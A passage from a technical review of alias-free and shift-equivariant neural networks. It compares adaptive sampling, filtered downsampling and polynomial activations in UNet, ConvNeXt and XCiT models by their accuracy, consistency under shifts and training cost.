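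Restoration quality hardly changed when the filtered stride replaced max pooling (32.24 and 32.22 decibels). A UNet's skip connections carry full-size feature maps to the upsampling half, so detail that the filters remove during downsampling can still reach the output. The finished network processed 290 images per second, while the starting one processed 2,114. A faster variant processed 552 but scored only 49.4 for equivariance.

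*Alias-Free ViT* applies the approach to XCiT, whose attention layers combine channels instead of positions. Each of these layers sets how strongly to combine two channels by multiplying their values at each position and summing the products. Shifting the image shifts both channels equally, so the sum stays the same, even for half-pixel shifts. The rest of the network needs changes like those in ConvNeXt. The paper also replaces strided convolutions at the start of the network with filtered ones.

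Polynomial activations reduced the accuracy of the small version, XCiT-Nano, from 70.4% to 65.8%, so the final design keeps GELU, and its consistency is slightly imperfect. The table compares three versions of the larger XCiT-Small on ImageNet. The worst-case columns give the accuracy under the most harmful cyclic shift of up to six steps in each direction, where a step is one pixel or half a pixel.

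| XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst case, whole pixels | Worst case, half pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The half-pixel test is undemanding for adaptive sampling, which gives the same output for shifts that differ by whole pixels. The whole grid of half-pixel shifts therefore contains only four different cases. Finer fractions of a pixel would produce more.

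Built-in invariance did not help the transformers learn from small datasets. When trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the alias-free XCiT-Small reached 83.4%, compared with 85.3% for the original. After pretraining on ImageNet, the two were nearly equal, at 85.8% and 85.6%.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it discards | Cost | Shifts it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex modulus in the first layer | The phase of the stripes in each treated channel | Half the computation of max pooling in those channels | Small shifts, including fractions of a pixel, approximately and in that layer only |
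| Adaptive sampling | Three of the four subgrids, like any stride of 2 | 11% more training time in ConvNeXt-T, 42% more in XCiT-Small | Whole-pixel cyclic shifts, exactly |
| Alias-free network | Frequencies too high for the next grid, after a non-linearity has moved some of their information lower | Five to seven times the training time in the classifiers | All cyclic shifts, exactly with polynomials and nearly so with GELU |

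The guarantees for adaptive sampling and alias-free networks hold for images that wrap around at the edges and for an object that moves across a uniform background, as in many retinal scans. They do not hold for a moving camera, which Michaeli and colleagues simulated by moving the crop by up to ten pixels. In that test, the alias-free network's worst-case accuracy was 2.9 points higher than the ordinary network's and 2.0 points higher than that of the network with adaptive sampling. In *UNet-AF*, the gain in equivariance shrank from 43 decibels for cyclic shifts to about 4 for moving crops.
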